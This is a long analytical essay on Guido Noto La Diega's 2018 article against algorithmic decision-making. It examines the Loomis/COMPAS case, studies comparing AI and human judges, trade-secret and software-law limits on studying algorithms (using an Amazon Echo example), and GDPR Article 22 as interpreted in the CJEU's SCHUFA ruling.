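# Guido Noto La Diega's "Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making" (2018): trade secrets, GDPR Article 22 and access to algorithms

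## The article and its ten arguments for human decision-makers

*Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* (2018), by Guido Noto La Diega, is a law article about decisions that computer programs make about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, crosses a border or goes to prison. Noto La Diega, then a lecturer at Northumbria University in England, published it in JIPITEC, the Journal of Intellectual Property, Information Technology and E-Commerce Law, a few weeks before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018. He argues that algorithms cannot and should not replace human decision-makers. Because they were already doing so, he added a practical part on what a lawyer could tell a client affected by such a decision.

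That part offers three legal routes and a rule for choosing among them. If the decision uses personal data, the client should rely on data protection law, above all Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a public body decided without personal data, the client should file a freedom of information request for the relevant documents. If a private firm decided without personal data, the client is left with the exceptions in intellectual property law, which let the lawful user of a program study it without the owner's consent. Freedom of information helps only after the decision. The intellectual property exceptions may give the client access to a program beforehand, but only the GDPR can stop its use. Because the GDPR treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data, a challenge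 to a decision about a named individual will nearly always start with the GDPR and use the other routes as supplements.

### State v Loomis

The article's leading example is a Wisconsin case. According to Noto La Diega, a young man got six years in prison "for merely attempting to flee a traffic officer" and driving a car without its owner's consent. On this account, the sentence was harsh because COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending, had rated him a threat to the community. He could not challenge the rating because the program's workings were secret, and the state's Supreme Court found no breach of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. In a companion working paper, *Against Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2018), Noto La Diega calls the sentence an algorithmic decision.

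The word "merely" leaves out the alleged drive-by shooting described in the judgment. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, records that prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car. They charged him with five counts, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges. The rest were "read in", which means that the court dismissed them but could still count them towards the sentence. The trial judge did so, as "a serious, aggravating factor". He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision, where the maximum was seventeen and a half years' imprisonment.

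COMPAS did play a part in the sentence. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, and the prosecution urged the judge to use the scores. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. When Loomis later asked for a new sentence, the judge said he would have imposed exactly the same one without the scores, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". That conclusion seems too generous, because the assurance came after the fact from the judge whose decision was being challenged, and nobody can check it. In the sentencing transcript, the score was one of several reasons, a smaller role than Noto La Diega claims but a larger one than the court accepted.

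The point about secrecy is also too broad. Loomis could see and dispute his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, but he could not see how Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, weighed the answers. Northpointe treated that as a trade secret, meaning information that the law protects because it is secret, is valuable for that reason and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to guard it. The justices knew little more than Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

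The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as decisive on whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must warn that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial skew. It must also say that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers meant it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

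Loomis is an odd leading example because a human judge chose the sentence, which probably keeps it out of the GDPR's narrow category of solely automated decisions, in which no human has a meaningful part. Noto La Diega also accepts, at the end of the article, that judges should use algorithms to make their decisions better and more consistent, provided they do not let the algorithms decide. The case does illustrate how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a judge weighed a score or deferred to it.

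### Whether machines can judge

The article takes the judge as its model decision-maker and starts with legal interpretation. A machine could do the job if meaning dropped out once somebody put the facts and the rules together. Noto La Diega says it does not, because legal language is vague, principles collide and someone has to choose. He sides with H. L. A. Hart, who held that judges have real discretion where the rules give no answer, against Ronald Dworkin, who held that legal questions have one right answer. An obvious compromise would be to give machines the easy cases. He rejects it on the ground that nobody can tell in advance which cases are easy, and that even applying a settled rule means interpreting it. (An Italian court that he discusses later does draw such a line, and accepts algorithms only for non-discretionary acts.)

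His example is poppers, alkyl nitrites that people inhale as a recreational drug. Parliament voted down amendments that would have exempted them from the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The Act's broad definition seemed to cover them, and police in Crawley seized some. But the government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had explained that poppers affect the nervous system only indirectly and so fall outside the definition, and they stayed legal. The example illustrates unpredictability better than it illustrates discretion. Noto La Diega has just said that judges now read statutes by their purpose and that the literal rule survives mostly as rhetoric, yet here a narrow technical reading prevailed over a purpose that Parliament had made plain. A machine that applied the definition literally might have reached the same result if it had the right pharmacological information.

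The best evidence in 2018 against Noto La Diega's arguments for human decision-makers was *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, by Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016). They took 584 cases about torture, fair trial and private life, half of which had ended in a finding of violation. They removed the section announcing the outcome and trained a classifier on the word sequences and topics in the remaining text. It predicted 79% of outcomes correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

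Noto La Diega had four objections to the study by Aletras and colleagues. He argued that getting 21% of human rights cases wrong would be "utterly unacceptable", that the errors needed better analysis, that the researchers proposed only an assisting tool, and that their program read published judgments rather than the applicants' own documents, so a human judge had already selected and interpreted the material. The last objection is by far the strongest. Aletras and colleagues conceded that the court may word its account of the facts to fit the outcome it prefers, though they thought several features of the procedure limited this danger. Their sample also covered only a small part of the court's work. In 2015 the court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and turned away some 83,700 applications, whose texts it does not report. The 21% objection is weaker than it sounds, because an "error"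 here is a disagreement with the court, and nobody measured how often a second panel of judges would have disagreed with the first.

Later work supported the worry about the data. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) used what its authors believed to be the first realistic test set for this court, and accuracy fell to 68.83%. They estimated that a court relying on such models would get more than 30% of its rulings wrong. Their models also didn't provide the reasons that judges must give for their decisions.

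Language models do give reasons, and that changed the experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that 31 US federal judges had already taken, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o mostly followed precedent, and sympathy hardly affected its rulings. The judges did the opposite, while law students who took the same test ruled much as GPT-4o did. Changing the instructions did not make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. Even when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

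This partly supports the article, since the machine did not decide as a human judge would, though that doesn't establish that it decided worse. Posner and Saran lean towards thinking that experienced judges depart from the rules for good reason, but a defendant whom the file happened to portray as unsympathetic might disagree. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes another experiment, on choice of law (which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute). Human judges reached inconsistent results and made occasional mistakes of fact or law, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

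*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and they got 72% of the facts right on average but scored below 40% on legal reasoning. But that is one exam, and the models are now at least a year old. The claim that no algorithm can interpret the law looks too strong for well-defined rules, though the claim that machines interpret it differently from experienced judges has held up better so far.

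The second argument is that human learning is holistic. Noto La Diega takes it from *Mind over Machine*, a 1986 book by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who described five stages from novice to expert and argued that an expert grasps a situation whole, without working through rules. On this view, a judge immersed in the world learns things that no one can code. The working paper gives the example of Marica Ricutti, a single mother in Milan who lost her job at Ikea after 17 years. She had swapped shifts by agreement to look after her children, but the scheduling system had no record of the swaps, so according to its data she rarely came to work.

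The Dreyfuses were writing about "rule-following computers", but machine learning, already dominant by 2018, picks up patterns from examples, which is closer to how they thought experts learn. Judges may also decide less holistically than they feel they do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Dhami and Ayton's 2001 finding that a simple decision tree with a handful of cues accurately models British bail decisions, though this does not prove that the judges reasoned that way. The Wisconsin court also doubted intuition, and Bradley repeated an earlier warning about conclusions on human nature that seem "intuitively correct at the moment". The problem in Ricutti's case was missing information more than missing intuition, and a manager who saw only the same records could have made the same mistake. The part of the argument that remains useful is that people can ask for the information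 they lack.

Noto La Diega wrote that AI was growing exponentially, so his points about feasibility might soon "prove to be wrong", especially in fields with many similar cases and plenty of precedent. For the other eight arguments he therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can interpret and learn as people do. The eight do not depend equally on that concession. The arguments about pluralism and democracy concern who may rightly hold power over other people, so better machines would not affect them. Those about bias, opacity and empathy are largely claims about what machines are like, and could become outdated. One of the feasibility arguments is, a little oddly, about legitimacy. He argues that even a perfect algorithm should not interpret Article 22, because the provision exists to protect people from algorithms.

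### Bias and the three black boxes

Bias is the first of the two reasons for distrusting algorithms. Noto La Diega takes a list of its causes from Alison Powell's evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry: opaque design choices, skewed data collection, skewed training data, tuning on the behaviour of test users, the machine's inability to correct consciously for a known bias, and the reuse of a system for a purpose its designers did not intend. COMPAS fits the last of these exactly and may fit others. Bradley cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputes this finding.

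The evidence on whether people do better is mixed. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that language models showed a smaller halo effect than people do, so a person's prestige influenced their judgments less. They showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see someone as more moral because another person has wronged them. Results varied considerably between models and between runs. These findings are hard to reconcile with the belief that machines are neutral, or with Noto La Diega's statement that algorithms are "as biased as the people who trained them", since the models' biases seem to differ from people's. He does concede that moving a decision into software may make its bias easier to see.

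Noto La Diega distinguishes three "black boxes" that limit access to algorithms. The technical one is the model itself, which may be too complex for anyone to trace. He imagines a neural network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms without revealing the risk factors, which would give a patient little reason to accept treatment. The organisational one is the firm, which is usually private and profit-seeking and has few duties of disclosure. The legal one is intellectual property, which can forbid people to examine an algorithm even when examining it would help.

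The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of opacity can leave the others in place. A court order to disclose source code, the human-readable text of a program, overcomes a trade secret but does little to explain a neural network. Noto La Diega quotes Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. He replies that the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy arguably still require it. The obstacle with COMPAS may have been more legal than technical. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* cites a study in which a simple model with four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS.

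### Six reasons to trust people

The remaining arguments concern what humans have and machines lack, and the first of them are the weakest in the article. One is that people copy the majority, which makes their behaviour consistent and predictable. Noto La Diega cites the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose subjects often went along with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. The title of the cited chapter refers to the "modification and distortion of judgment", which would be a fault in a judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, say that a judge must be open to persuasion by both sides and still reach an independent view, without bending to the better advocate or to other judges. They have built a test for this from 15 split appeal decisions in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Models argue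 each side at varying levels of skill, and another model decides. If its ruling follows the advocate's skill, it is too easily persuaded.

Noto La Diega recognises that majorities can oppress minorities, and he offers the fear of sanctions as a safeguard. He argues that people obey the law to avoid punishment, whereas nobody can jail an algorithm or seize its assets. This is true, and a fair reason to worry about a bank or an employer that blames its software, although the law can still fine the bank. But fear of punishment can make judging worse, which is why legal systems commonly shield judges from personal liability for their rulings.

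The next argument concerns hypocrisy. People who must justify themselves in public have to give respectable reasons, and the habit may civilise them. Noto La Diega quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who says that an audience will "replace the language of interest by the language of reason". The rest of that sentence says that an audience will also "replace impartial motives by passionate ones", which is a serious cost for a judge, and the article does not comment on it. The argument also sits awkwardly with one of Posner's objections to AI judges, made in the lecture that University of Chicago Law School reported. He objects that the reasons they give may not be what actually drives their decisions. That gap between stated and real reasons is hypocrisy, and Posner says human judges have it too. If it civilises people, its disqualifying machines needs an explanation. Elster might answer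 that people are influenced by the reasons they give in public, while a program has no interests for those reasons to restrain.

Pluralism is a better argument. If engineers could copy the best judge in the world into every courtroom, somebody would have to pick that judge, and minority views and legal innovation might suffer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) offers some support for this concern. It found much more disagreement among people than among language models on legal questions, even across different model families, settings and prompts, so a court system run on such models would tend towards uniform rulings. Still, not all human variety deserves protection. The same paper cites Eren and Mocan's finding that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team suffered an upset defeat. Software doesn't have to be uniform either. *The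 Judge Variable* (2025) trained separate models on the past rulings of individual judges, though somebody would still have to choose which judges to copy.

Noto La Diega argues that empathy brings justice to decisions that would be too harsh if based on law alone. He follows the legal scholar Thomas Colby, who defines empathy as the ability to understand other people's perspectives and feel their emotions. Colby considers it necessary for neutrality because a judge must empathise with everyone involved. Posner and Saran's experiment, in which GPT-4o was indifferent to the defendant's character, does not clearly support this argument. The human judges were moved by sympathy for one party, whereas Colby's empathy extends to the victims too, so the experiment does not show whether the judges were being merciful or playing favourites.

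The last argument concerns democracy. Elected politicians debate laws in public, and judges either win elections or undergo legal training. Software comes from a small community of programmers, many of whom work for a few large companies that answer to nobody outside. This objection still applies to newer technology. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that a legitimate act of interpretation requires something more, which supporters of language models have not managed to describe. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), a US appeals court took up the point in February 2026 after a trial judge told a newspaper about using AI on a case. The court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Posner wants a human to flip the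 coin in a close case, "so we can argue about it".

But elected legislatures can also approve the use of algorithms. Bradley lists several American states, including Kentucky, Ohio and Pennsylvania, that had already written risk assessment into sentencing law. This makes the democratic objection harder to make against the use of a score as such. The objection remains as strong against the weights inside a program like COMPAS, which no legislature debated and which the company that sells the program does not disclose.

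## Trade secrets, copyright and patents: the buyer of an Amazon Echo

The makers of COMPAS withheld its weights, calling them a trade secret. Noto La Diega treats such secrecy as part of a wider problem, the legal black box. A software firm can hold copyright in its code, patents on what the code does, database rights in the data behind it and trade secrets in whatever it has not published, and it can add its own contract terms. Anyone who overcomes one of these protections still faces the others. In his heading for this part of the article, he calls intellectual property "more a problem, than a solution", and he puts most of the blame on trade secrets.

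The same overlap exists in the United States. Katyal (2019), in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, notes that copyright and patent law are meant to circulate ideas and trade secrecy to hide them, yet a software developer can rely on all three at once. Because copyright and patent protection for software have grown and shrunk, secrecy has become the safe choice. Katyal opens with a 2017 bill that would have required New York City agencies to publish the source code of programs used for policing, penalties and services. Critics warned of security risks, and the council created a task force instead.

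### What makes an algorithm a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943), information is a trade secret if people who work in the field do not generally know it or have easy access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. An algorithm can easily meet these conditions. Suppose Amazon has a formula that determines which product its voice assistant, Alexa, suggests first. The formula is a trade secret if competitors don't know it and would gain from knowing it, and if Amazon guards it with passwords, encryption and confidentiality agreements. Amazon doesn't have to register it, and the protection lasts as long as the formula stays secret.

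Trade secret law allows a competitor to work out the same formula independently. It usually also allows a competitor to buy the product and take it apart, unless the buyer has promised not to. The article's main example depends on such a promise.

### The argument for the Echo's buyer

Noto La Diega imagines someone who buys an Amazon Echo, a speaker that gives access to Alexa. Amazon's terms forbid the user to "reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble" the Alexa service. The Trade Secrets Directive lets people observe, study, disassemble or test a product they lawfully possess, but only if they are "free from any legally valid duty to limit the acquisition" of the secret. A contract term looks like such a duty, so on this reading Amazon can remove that freedom through its terms.

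Copyright law leads to the opposite result. Article 5(3) of the European Union's Software Directive (*Directive 2009/24/EC*, 2009) allows anyone with a right to use a copy of a program to observe, study or test how it functions, without the owner's permission, to work out the ideas behind it. Article 8 voids any contract term to the contrary. Noto La Diega concludes that the Software Directive prevails because it is the more specific law, and that Amazon's clause is therefore unenforceable.

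He draws support from a dispute between SAS Institute, which sells statistical software, and World Programming, which wrote a similar program after studying a licensed copy of SAS's. The licence permitted use of that copy only for learning the SAS system. In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the CJEU ruled that copyright does not protect a program's functions, programming language or file formats, and that a licensee may observe, study and test the program. The English High Court added in 2013 that the owner cannot restrict the purposes for which a licensee does so. It also did not matter that some of the employees who studied the program had never clicked to accept the licence, because a colleague had accepted it for the company. The Court of Appeal upheld the result for different reasons.

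Noto La Diega's conclusion is partly right, though not for the reason he gives. Article 8 of the European Union's Software Directive begins by making the directive "without prejudice" to other laws, including trade secrets and contract law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it overrides trade secrets law. A better argument relies on the wording of the Trade Secrets Directive. If a ban on observing a program is void, it isn't a "legally valid duty" under that directive, so the buyer may observe the program under both directives and neither has to prevail. Amazon could reply that the ban is void only for the purposes of copyright. *SAS* doesn't settle that point, because the dispute concerned copyright and a licence, not trade secrets.

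The freedom to observe is also narrow. Observing a program means running it and watching what it does. Decompiling it means turning machine code back into something a programmer can read, which Article 6 of the Software Directive separately allows for making different programs work together. Most of Amazon's ban on decompiling and disassembling therefore still stands. The Echo's owner may ask Alexa the same question repeatedly and write down the answers, but may not decompile the code to find out why they differ. Alexa also runs largely on Amazon's servers, while Article 5(3) covers people with a right to use "a copy" of a program, which the speaker's owner arguably doesn't have for software on those servers.

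The clause may not bind the buyer. Noto La Diega takes it from the Alexa Voice Service Agreement, which looks like a contract for companies that build Alexa into their own products. One of his footnotes mentions an update to that agreement for developers living in India.

The CJEU has since slightly expanded the right to decompile, in *Top System v Belgian State* (C-13/20, 2021). Selor, which recruits staff for the Belgian government, used applications built partly on Top System's software. As De Bandt's *The Court of Justice provides clarity on software decompilation by licensees* explains, Selor decompiled some of that software to stop a persistent malfunction, and Top System objected that Article 6 did not allow this. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors without meeting the conditions of Article 6. According to IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of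 a computer program may decompile that program*, the purchaser may decompile only as far as the correction requires, must respect the contract and may not use the result for anything else. The contract may regulate how the purchaser corrects errors but, as the law firm Wiggin notes, it cannot ban correcting them.

An Echo owner with a faulty speaker could perhaps rely on this ruling to decompile whatever software is on the device. Someone who thinks a program's decision was unfair probably could not, because a program can produce unfair decisions while working as its maker intended. Even if the unfairness counted as an error, the limit on using decompiled code seems to bar them from producing the code as evidence.

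Manufacturers can also use digital locks. In his book chapter *The Internet of Things (You Don’t Own) under Bourgeois Law*, Noto La Diega (2023) criticises the law for making it unlawful to break such a lock even without proof that anyone infringed the underlying copyright. In practice, this lets the manufacturer decide which lawful uses customers can actually make.

### Defences for someone who has the secret

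If trade secrets law does prevail, a person who has obtained or published an algorithm needs a defence. English law has a flexible one, under which confidentiality gives way where the public interest requires disclosure, for instance because the owner has broken a legal obligation. The defendant must show that disclosure is in the public interest, not merely interesting to the public. Noto La Diega suggests that a firm might breach such an obligation by making an algorithm completely inaccessible, which defeats the right to study it. This seems a stretch, since the Software Directive lets users study the copies they have but doesn't oblige anyone to supply one.

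The Trade Secrets Directive is less generous. It protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the general public interest, and people who exercise their freedom of expression and information. Noto La Diega feared that courts would limit the freedom of expression defence to journalists and whistleblowers. Croatia, the only country to have implemented the directive when he wrote, seemed to have restricted its exception to journalists.

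He returned to the subject in 2020 in *The Internet of Things at the Intersection of Data Protection*, written with Cristiana Sappa, a business law scholar who drafted most of its discussion of trade secrets. By then the UK had kept its old law of confidence alongside the new rules, but trade secret owners could sue under the old law only where it gave them wider protection. A court might read this as excluding the public interest defence, because the defence weakens the owner's position. Noto La Diega and Sappa answer that the restriction applies to owners who sue, and that defendants can always use the defence. They also rely on another exception in the directive, for anyone protecting a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law. Data protection is such an interest, so an Echo buyer who obtained an Amazon trade secret containing their own personal data could argue that they acquired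 it lawfully.

Their paper also shows that it can be hard to tell what counts as secret. In *Mars v Teknowledge*, an English judge held that encrypting information in a product on sale does not make it confidential, because anyone can learn to decrypt it. But in *Volkswagen v Garcia* (2013), the High Court temporarily stopped the defendants from publishing an algorithm used in car immobilisers, which they had extracted from a program they found online. The danger of mass car theft was a major reason for the decision, so the case may be of little help to a company whose algorithm ranks products. With machine learning, even the firm that owns a model may not know its rules. Noto La Diega and Sappa say that the firm cannot simply assume that trade secrets law covers those rules. It would first need tests confirming that the model works differently from what is already known. They acknowledge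 that Tanya Aplin, a specialist in trade secrets law, takes the opposite view.

These defences all help a person who already has the secret, but none of them makes Amazon disclose it. In March 2019 one of the two scholars formally requested their personal data from Amazon. The company sent a spreadsheet of times, device codes, countries and software versions, without explanation. The spreadsheet left out any profile Amazon had built from the data, and Amazon did not comply when they asked for more. They conjecture that trade secrets were the reason, but Amazon did not confirm this.

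### Patents

A patented method is public, but testing it may infringe the patent. Under the European Patent Convention, an applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a specialist to carry it out, and in return gets the right to stop others from using it. UK law makes two relevant exceptions. One covers private, non-commercial use, even if the resulting information turns out to have commercial value. The other covers experiments that try to discover something unknown or test a hypothesis, but not demonstrations that a product works as its maker claims. Noto La Diega argues that this second exception can cover a person contesting a decision, because that person wants to show that the invention does *not* work as claimed. The argument is clever, but he cites no court that has accepted it, and permission to experiment on a bank's program is of little use to someone who can't get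 access to it.

He also cites patent figures as evidence that firms are monopolising algorithms. In September 2017 he searched the US patent database and found 481,608 specifications that mentioned algorithms, more than 67% of them from the previous ten years. Nearly 13% of the patents granted in the latest twelve months mentioned algorithms, compared with just under 10% at the start of the decade.

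These figures include patents that mention algorithms without claiming them. A patent's specification describes the invention, but only its claims define what other people may not do. A patent on a washing machine, for example, might mention an algorithm for balancing the drum but claim only the drum. The article's abstract is therefore too strong when it says that nearly half a million patented inventions "concern algorithms". Noto La Diega notes a possible error in the other direction, since some applicants may avoid the word because abstract ideas are not patentable. The yearly number of US patents of all kinds also rose by 87% over the period, which accounts for more than half of the increase in those mentioning algorithms. And since patents require publication, an increase in them is poor evidence of secrecy.

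Europe's stricter patent rules may encourage more secrecy about algorithms. The European Patent Office regards an algorithm as a mathematical method, which can contribute to a patentable invention only if it serves a technical purpose. Its appeal boards have held that classifying text is not a technical purpose. They could take the same view of a program that sorts loan applicants, which would give its owner another reason to keep it secret.

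### Why the route rarely helps

Noto La Diega calls the intellectual property route weak, for four reasons. The overlapping rights are very hard to separate. There was no precedent for using the copyright exceptions to open up an algorithm. Studying a program takes skills that most people would have to hire, and it is unclear whether a hired expert would count as a lawful user, because *SAS* concerned a licensee's own employees. Most importantly, the right to study a program belongs to the lawful user of a copy, and an applicant refused by a bank's program is rarely a lawful user, because the bank holds the licence. The buyer of an Echo has a better claim to be one but hasn't been refused anything, so the example suits a discussion of software law better than an article about algorithmic decisions.

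### Whether secrecy and disclosure can be reconciled

Later scholars disagree about how much of the law needs to change. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, argues that current law overprotects AI, because it is getting easier for firms to claim source code, algorithms and training data as trade secrets, and harder for outsiders to dispute those claims. Kilic wants legislators to add clear public interest exceptions, like the limits on other intellectual property rights. Gikay (2025), in *Trade secrecy in automated decisions*, opposes going further, whether by abolishing trade secrecy for some automated decisions or by making firms patent their algorithms instead. Gikay considers both proposals unjustified and unnecessary, because judges can already balance the competing interests under existing law, as some American courts have done.

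Gikay also complains that moderate scholars call for a balance without explaining how a judge should strike it. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but less so of Noto La Diega. He never asked for abolition, and he proposed that courts order access to personal data covered by a trade secret on terms that preserve the secret's commercial value, for instance by forbidding the recipient to share the data.

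Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, offer a fuller procedure, in which a firm that wants to withhold information must prove that it is a trade secret, an independent authority decides and records its reasons, and the firm discloses as much as it can. They borrow the model partly from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a CJEU case about a person's access to their own data, and apply it to Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Margoni and King doubt that such a summary would often reveal a real trade secret. Much training data comes from public sources, though the method of selecting it might qualify as a trade secret. Courts in several EU countries have also routinely rejected claims as vague as "all company information".

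Their procedure is more useful than a general appeal to balance because it specifies who has to prove what and who decides. But it works only if another law requires disclosure. Article 53 does so only for general-purpose models, and a loan applicant could not learn from a summary of training data why the bank refused the loan.

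## GDPR Article 22 and the right to an explanation: the refused loan applicant

Software law is of little use to a loan applicant rejected by a bank's program, but the applicant can rely on the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

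When Noto La Diega wrote, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, had never interpreted Article 22. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it first did so in December 2023. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

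### What Article 22 prohibits

A "right not to be subject" to a decision could mean that banks must not make such decisions, or only that applicants may object to them. A right to object is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a program decided. Noto La Diega argued for a general prohibition, as did the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection regulators that then advised on EU law. The CJEU agreed, holding that Article 22 contains "a prohibition in principle", which a company can breach even if nobody complains.

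Nobody has a legal right to a loan, so a refusal may have to qualify as a "similarly significant" effect. Noto La Diega worried about the word "similarly", which was not in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. It might exclude serious harms that don't resemble legal ones, such as the professional opportunities a person loses after a permanent ban from a popular social network. The regulators answered that only the size of the effect has to be similar. For loans there is little doubt, because recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but do not bind by themselves.)

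"Solely" is harder to interpret. According to the regulators' guidelines, Article 22 applies if a program decides on a loan and sends out the answer without meaningful human input, but not if a person decides using an automated profile. Noto La Diega saw a large grey area between the two. An applicant can't see what the bank's employee did, and the employee may be unable to review a program that relies on opaque models or on other companies' secrets. He proposed applying Article 22 unless a human clearly makes the final decision. He also endorsed the regulators' warning that companies can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely approve whatever the program produces.

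The CJEU reached a broader result by looking at the agency instead of the bank. It held that SCHUFA's score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and SCHUFA produced the score by automated means. On this reasoning, a bank employee's signature does not take the score outside Article 22. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

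The CJEU's ruling goes further than the article, which expected that interim steps would "only rarely" count as decisions. It also undermines the regulators' loan example. But the court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for that reliance to count as strong. A bank that weighs the score against an applicant's income, and quite often lends to people with poor scores, may still be outside Article 22.

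### Contract, consent and law

A bank that uses a solely automated decision needs one of three exceptions, the obvious one being that the decision is necessary for entering into a contract. Noto La Diega reads "necessary" strictly, so a bank cannot rely on this exception if a method that intrudes less on privacy is available. The exception would then rarely apply, since a bank could pay someone to read almost any loan application. A bank might reply that paying staff to assess thousands of small online loans is not a realistic alternative.

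He calls the consent exception "problematic" because a bank could make every applicant agree to an automated decision before it considers a loan. The GDPR partly answers this elsewhere by requiring that consent be freely given, which a company will struggle to show if it made consent a condition of the contract. It is harder to answer his other objection, that it is unclear how anyone can give informed consent to a process nobody can explain to them.

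The exception for decisions authorised by law worried Noto La Diega because governments could use it for a "potentially infinite number of purposes", even to disbar an unethical barrister. The CJEU has since held that such a law must respect the GDPR's general principles and may not settle in advance how to balance the interests of the company and the individual. In OQ's case, the only law that might have authorised the decision was a German provision on credit scores. The German court doubted that it was adequate, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that court to decide, but warned that without a valid law SCHUFA would breach the prohibition.

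Even where an exception applies, the applicant keeps some rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures". Noto La Diega argued that the same minimum must apply there, because under recital 71 there should be safeguards "in any case". The CJEU later said the same minimum applies.

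According to the regulators, the human reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider everything relevant, including new information from the applicant. This could have helped someone like Marica Ricutti, whose shift swaps were missing from her employer's data. Noto La Diega calls the right to human review "a major victory" for people who prefer human decisions. In a footnote he mentions that Dimitra Kamarinou and colleagues proposed the opposite, that people should sometimes be able to appeal to a machine against a human decision.

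A stricter rule applies to sensitive data. A bank may not base a solely automated decision on an applicant's health records, for example, unless the applicant explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Noto La Diega describes this last condition too narrowly, as the interest of public health.

### The dispute over a right to an explanation

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to know the reasons for it. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, along with its significance and "envisaged consequences". Article 15 lets the applicant request the same information. None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 does, but it isn't binding.

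Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in a 2017 paper that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. Companies must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 at about the time they collect the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. A person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, but that article uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, including "envisaged", which refers to the future. The legislators also considered putting a right to an explanation into the binding text but left it in the recital. Wachter and her colleagues call this "a purposeful change" in a passage that Noto La Diega quotes.

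Noto La Diega concedes that Article 22, read literally, contains no right to an explanation. He derives one from the GDPR's purpose, which is to strengthen people's rights over their data, and from recital 71, which he says should guide how Article 22 is read. He adds that telling someone about the "significance" of a decision means giving real examples of how it may affect them, and that Article 12 requires companies to communicate in clear and plain language. He also says the European Commission has expressly recognised that recitals are pivotal, though his source is a speech at a seminar on legislative drafting. None of this really answers the point about the drafting history, because if the legislators deliberately kept the right out of Article 22, a general purpose of protecting people is a weak reason to put it back.

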